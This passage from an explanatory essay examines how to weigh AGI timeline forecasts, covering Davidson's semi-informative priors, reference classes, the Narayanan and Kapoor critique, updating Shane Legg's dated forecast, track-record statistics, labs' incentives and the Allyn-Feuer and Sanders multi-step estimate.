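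He therefore prefers a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. The table applies his formulas to the 70 years from 1956 to 2026.

| First-year chance | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Seventy years without AGI cut the annual chance under Laplace's rule to a thirty-sixth of its starting value, but cut the 1/300 estimate by less than a fifth. Someone who always expected AGI to be hard should not be very surprised that it hasn't arrived. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. Anyone who thinks that is very unlikely must have another reason, such as a belief that AGI would always take hundreds or thousands of years.

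Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for counting trials, since far more people and computing power are devoted to AI now than in 1960. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' effort, and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two were higher because both inputs were growing quickly, so many more trials would fit into the coming years. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is at least two trials a year if each doubling counts as one. Davidson's overall estimate, made in 2021, was 8% by 2036, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

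The starting date matters less if each year is weighted by its technological progress. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so someone could start counting in 5000 BC, which cuts Davidson's 4% to 0.2%. But much less technological progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one, and when Davidson weights the years accordingly, the estimate returns to about 3%.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's visual guide to Davidson's framework, called the framework "useless" because a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning and so can't have a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of identical trials. He compared his framework with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two gave annual chances within a factor of two of each other. The first-year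 chance is also easier to judge when restated over a longer period. For example, a first-year chance of 1/300 implies a 14% chance of success within 50 years, which people can reasonably argue is too high or too low.

The framework deliberately ignores all evidence about how close AGI is. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026, AI is doing a growing share of the labs' own research, so the omission probably makes those estimates too low. Readers should start with the base rate, and a lab that claims a higher probability has to supply evidence for the difference.

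### Which cases to compare AGI with

Davidson's first-year chances come from four reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases. The last column shows the ten-year chance that each first-year chance implies after 70 years without AGI.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
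| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same class: lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

He considers ambitious technologies the most relevant class. His 11 examples, from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, took a median of 75 years to succeed. But he picked them because they succeeded, so his conservative estimate tries to correct for the projects that failed. He uses the limit from technologies under development in 2020 to check for absurd results. By his count, researchers were working on about ten of them and would probably finish fewer than one every 20 years, so a method that gave each one a high chance would predict too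 many revolutions. The data on mathematical conjectures are the best of the four, but proving a theorem has the least in common with building AGI.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, go further and argue that no reference class fits. They are writing about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not the date of AGI, but part of their argument applies to both.

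Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some events are much easier to predict than others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. A car insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison. Political events are harder to predict. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, so a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far harder still. They argue that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Whether anyone will develop it is partly a question about timelines, so their objection is relevant to AGI forecasts too.

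The table gives them some support. Its estimates run from 0.3% to 7.8%, about a 24-fold range before rounding, compared with the insurer's 20%. But none of the four classes comes close to a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, so a lab that claims a chance that high needs specific evidence about AI and can't rely on the general history of technology.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends giving probabilities to such events. Hickman works for Metaculus, which has an obvious interest in the question. According to an automatic summary posted with the paper, one of her arguments is that probabilities create accountability, because people can track who makes accurate predictions about AI. This is a good argument for questions that will resolve soon, but it's much weaker for events that are decades away or that would leave nobody to score the predictions.

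A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to AGI dates. Someone who rejects every reference class for AGI loses the grounds for calling a lab's date far-fetched as well as the grounds for believing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their method and evidence rather than stop publishing, so that policymakers can judge whether the reasons are good enough for the decision at hand. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available but points out that analysts don't have to ask for them as single probabilities.

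One alternative is to test the decision against every estimate in the range. The retraining scheme in an earlier section was worth starting if the chance of AGI within the planning period was above 10%. If that period is ten years, every estimate in the table is too low to justify the scheme. A government that started it anyway would be relying on evidence about recent progress, so it could concentrate on checking that evidence instead of arguing about reference classes.

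### What passing years should do to a date

In the archive of old predictions, dates for human-level AI tended to fall about 20 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the year. This pattern does not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

If AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is 20 years away. If 20 years pass without AGI and the annual chance is still 3.4%, an honest forecaster should again say 20 years. The chance of 60 years passing without AGI is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. A forecaster who said "20 years" in 1966, 1986 and 2006 could therefore have been right about the annual chance each time and just been unlucky.

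The years without AGI still count against that forecaster. A rival who had put the median 100 years away would have given 60 years without AGI a 66% chance, so the record favours the rival by about 5 to 1. The forecaster should also learn something about the annual chance from 60 years of failure. In Davidson's framework, someone who starts with a first-year chance of 1/21 has a median 20 years away, but after 60 failures the median is 80 years away. A forecaster who still says "20 years" needs a reason, such as technical progress that makes up for the failures.

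Short-term forecasts can be tested more often, so bad luck is much less likely to explain a long record of failure. If a lab says that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within two years, and renews the forecast each time it expires, the chance of five failures in a row is only about 3%. Ten years of "two years away" is therefore stronger evidence against a forecaster than 60 years of "20 years away", which includes only three failures.

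A date that never moves has the opposite problem, because repeating it is a bolder claim each year. Shane Legg's 2011 forecast gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. If he spread the 40 percentage points between those dates evenly, at four a year, then by the end of 2026, 42 of his 100 points have gone to years that passed without AGI. Only eight of the remaining 58 fall in 2027 and 2028, so the chance of AGI by 2028 is now 8/58, or about 14%.

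| End of year | Chance of AGI by 2028, from passing time alone | Likelihood ratio needed to hold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | 1.3 |
| 2022 | 32% | 2.1 |
| 2024 | 24% | 3.1 |
| 2026 | 14% | 6.3 |
| 2027 | 7% | 12.5 |

Holding the forecast at 50% is reasonable if other evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 6, meaning that the progress of the past 15 years is about six times as probable if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Two independent pieces of evidence with ratios of 2.5 each would be enough. The 65% that Legg reportedly gives now would need a ratio of nearly 12.

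These ratios depend on the points being spread evenly. If 12 of the 40 points had been in 2027 and 2028, the remaining chance would be 19% and the ratio needed would be only about 4. Impressive progress also supports the earlier date only to the extent that it would be surprising if the later date were right. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 would still have expected a good deal of progress by 2026.

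### How many claims make a record

A lab's past forecasts should show how much to trust its current claim, but short records are noisy. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten claims at 80% confidence will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time, so a reader who dismisses everyone with that record will also dismiss some forecasters who deserve trust.

We can use likelihood ratios to measure how quickly a longer track record helps distinguish a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. If the overconfident forecaster's 80% claims come true only 60% of the time, each 80% claim that comes true multiplies the odds that a forecaster is calibrated by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and each one that fails halves those odds (0.2/0.4).

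| Record | What it favours |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Overconfident, by 2.8 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | Calibrated, by 2.5 to 1 |
| 40 of 50 | Calibrated, by 97 to 1 |

Getting 8 of 10 forecasts right is the same success rate as getting 40 of 50 right, but only the longer record comes close to showing how reliable a lab's forecasts are. None of the labs appears to have close to 50 scored claims with probabilities attached.

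The previous section listed nine claims by labs and their staff. Seven could be scored, and three of those counted as met. If a calibrated group had given each of the seven an 80% chance, three or fewer would be met only about 3% of the time. At 60%, that would happen 29% of the time. The 80% and 60% are illustrative, because most of the speakers gave no probability. The count is a reason to doubt that "will" means 80% when a lab leader uses it, but it can't be used to grade any one lab, because the claims came from different people at different companies.

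Claims that depend on the same trend provide less evidence about a lab's accuracy than the same number of independent claims. A standard correction divides the number of claims, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. If the correlation were 0.3, for example, ten claims would contain about as much information as three independent ones. A lab that wants a useful record should forecast different kinds of things, such as prices, accidents and hiring as well as benchmark scores.

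No realistic track record can test very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. The other is better, but if they forecast separate sets of events, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show this reliably. If they forecast the same events, something like 100,000 would be enough, which is still unrealistic. This matters for people who put AGI's annual chance at 0.1% or 1%, since both figures would look equally good for decades, but much less for a lab that claims a 50% chance within two years.

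### When the source wants to be believed

Labs gain from seeming close to AGI, and in models of cheap talk, listeners discount claims from speakers with this kind of incentive. A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a 20% chance to AGI within two years. If that is true, there is a 90% chance that a lab would announce "two years". If it is false, there is still a 60% chance, because the announcement helps the lab raise money. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the announcement should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to only 27%.

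The ratio can be this low even if the lab is honest. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join, so the lab's staff may sincerely believe the claim in most of the cases where it is false. A reader who is sure that the lab's leaders are honest therefore still can't rule out that they are mistaken.

With the same inputs, silence would be more informative than the announcement. The lab keeps quiet 10% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, so its silence lowers the probability that the claim is true from 20% to 6%. This holds only if readers have good reason to expect an announcement. If lawyers would stop the lab from giving a date whether or not the claim was true, readers would learn nothing from its silence.

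Private evidence can make a claim more convincing, but only if someone without the lab's incentives examines it. For example, an outside reviewer who sees the lab's internal results might agree with "two years" 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A scored record also helps, because it lets readers estimate how often the lab raises false alarms. Suppose the lab had correctly predicted nine of ten past milestones that arrived on time, and had wrongly predicted only two of ten that didn't.

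| What the reader knows (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's announcement only | 1.5 | 27% |
| The announcement, from a lab with a good scored record | 4.5 | 53% |
| The announcement of a lab with no record, confirmed by a reviewer | 6 | 60% |

The last row multiplies 1.5 by the reviewer's ratio of 4, which is correct only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the lab's. A reviewer who reads the lab's own summary will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the combined ratio could be barely higher than 1.5. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, which made its review closer to independent, though it was assessing the pace of research and not an AGI date.

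Agreement among several labs has the same weakness. If three labs each make an announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and their errors are independent, a 20% probability rises to 46%. If all three are following the same fashion among investors, it rises only to 27%, the same as after one announcement. The hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are staking on AI may not be separate confirmation either. Sarma and colleagues warn that the firms investing most often give the earliest dates, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. Fear of falling behind a rival could also explain much of the spending. RAND rates investment as a fairly robust signal that the industry believes in near-term progress but gives specific AGI dates its lowest rating.

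A statement that goes against a lab's interests deserves more weight. If a lab about to sell shares announced that AGI was at least ten years away, it would be unlikely to say so if the claim were false. A reader should still check which interests are involved, because a lab facing new regulation might want to seem further from AGI than it is.

A reader also needs a reason to start at 20%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson's formula gives only a 0.5% chance of AGI within two years. An announcement with a ratio of 1.5 raises that to 0.8%, and one with a ratio of 6 raises it to 3%. To get from 0.5% to 20% before the lab has made its claim, a reader needs other evidence with a combined ratio of about 46. Measurements of recent progress might provide it. But if part of the reader's 20% came from hearing lab leaders talk about short timelines, the reader shouldn't count that part again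 when one of them makes an announcement.

### Whether a good record carries over to AGI

A lab could forecast benchmarks, revenue and product dates well and still be wrong about AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an accurate election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record shouldn't make anyone more worried about aliens, because predicting elections is too different a task. They think skill does carry over between AI milestones, so a good record on past milestones is evidence about the next one. AGI is closer to those milestones than to an alien landing, but people disagree about what would count as reaching it.

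Two forecasters with good records, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a forecast that few others believed. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%.

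Ted Sanders had placed 15th in a technology forecasting tournament with about 10,000 sign-ups, though most didn't stay active. He had come first among about 1,000 entrants in a 2014 contest on the size of the US economy and won about $4,200 in the 2022 persuasion tournament. He worked at OpenAI, but the paper states that it reflects neither the company's beliefs nor its private information. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, had no tournament record but listed public predictions that came true, including a January 2020 warning that the new coronavirus might kill tens of millions of people. He acknowledged that other predictions had gone less well, so his list can't be scored as a track record.

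The 0.4% comes from multiplying ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to do one person's work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
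| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Definitions explain some of their disagreement with other forecasters. Without the steps on cost, robots, and chips and power, their estimates give about 9%, which is closer to the chance they imply for AGI as many people use the term. But that same year, the successful forecasters at Samotsvety had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%. Forecasters with good records on other questions disagreed widely here, so a reader can't use those records to choose between them.

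The structure of the calculation matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. They checked for two errors that would make the result too low: ignoring other routes to AGI, and forgetting that success at one step makes later steps more likely. They believe they avoided both. But adding ten percentage points to every step, up to a maximum of 100%, raises the result from 0.4% to 2.3%. Few people can tell whether their estimate for something like robot production is ten points too low, and no tournament tests that skill.

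A reader also has to be very sure of a forecast's source to accept an extreme forecast. If a reader would otherwise say 27%, near the middle of the judges' range, and gives the paper's model a 50% chance of being sound, the reader's new estimate is about 14%. To get below 1%, the reader would have to be 98% sure of the model, and no forecasting record justifies that much confidence about a new kind of question. The same arithmetic applies if a lab gives a 95% chance of AGI within two years. A reader who starts at 20% would need to be 93% sure of the lab's judgment to reach 90%.

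Readers will be able to check parts of the paper long before 2043. It forecasts that computer hardware will become at most about 100 times as cost- and energy-efficient within 15 years, which at a steady pace means roughly a ninefold improvement by 2030. If the real improvement is much larger, the cost step was probably too pessimistic, regardless of how the two men did in earlier tournaments.

Readers can adjust the likelihood ratio for doubt about whether a lab's forecasting skill carries over to AGI. The lab with the good scored record had a false-alarm rate of 20% on past milestones, compared with 60% for a lab with no record. If there is an even chance that its skill carries over, readers should expect a false alarm 40% of the time when AGI is not two years away. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4.5 to 2.25, and the lab's announcement raises the probability that AGI is two years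 away from 20% to 36%, instead of 53%. If the record covered mostly exam scores, a reader might put the chance of transfer at 20%, which would bring the probability of AGI to 30%. If it consisted of forecasts about when AI would finish month-long research projects unaided, an 80% chance of transfer might be fair, and the probability would be 45%.
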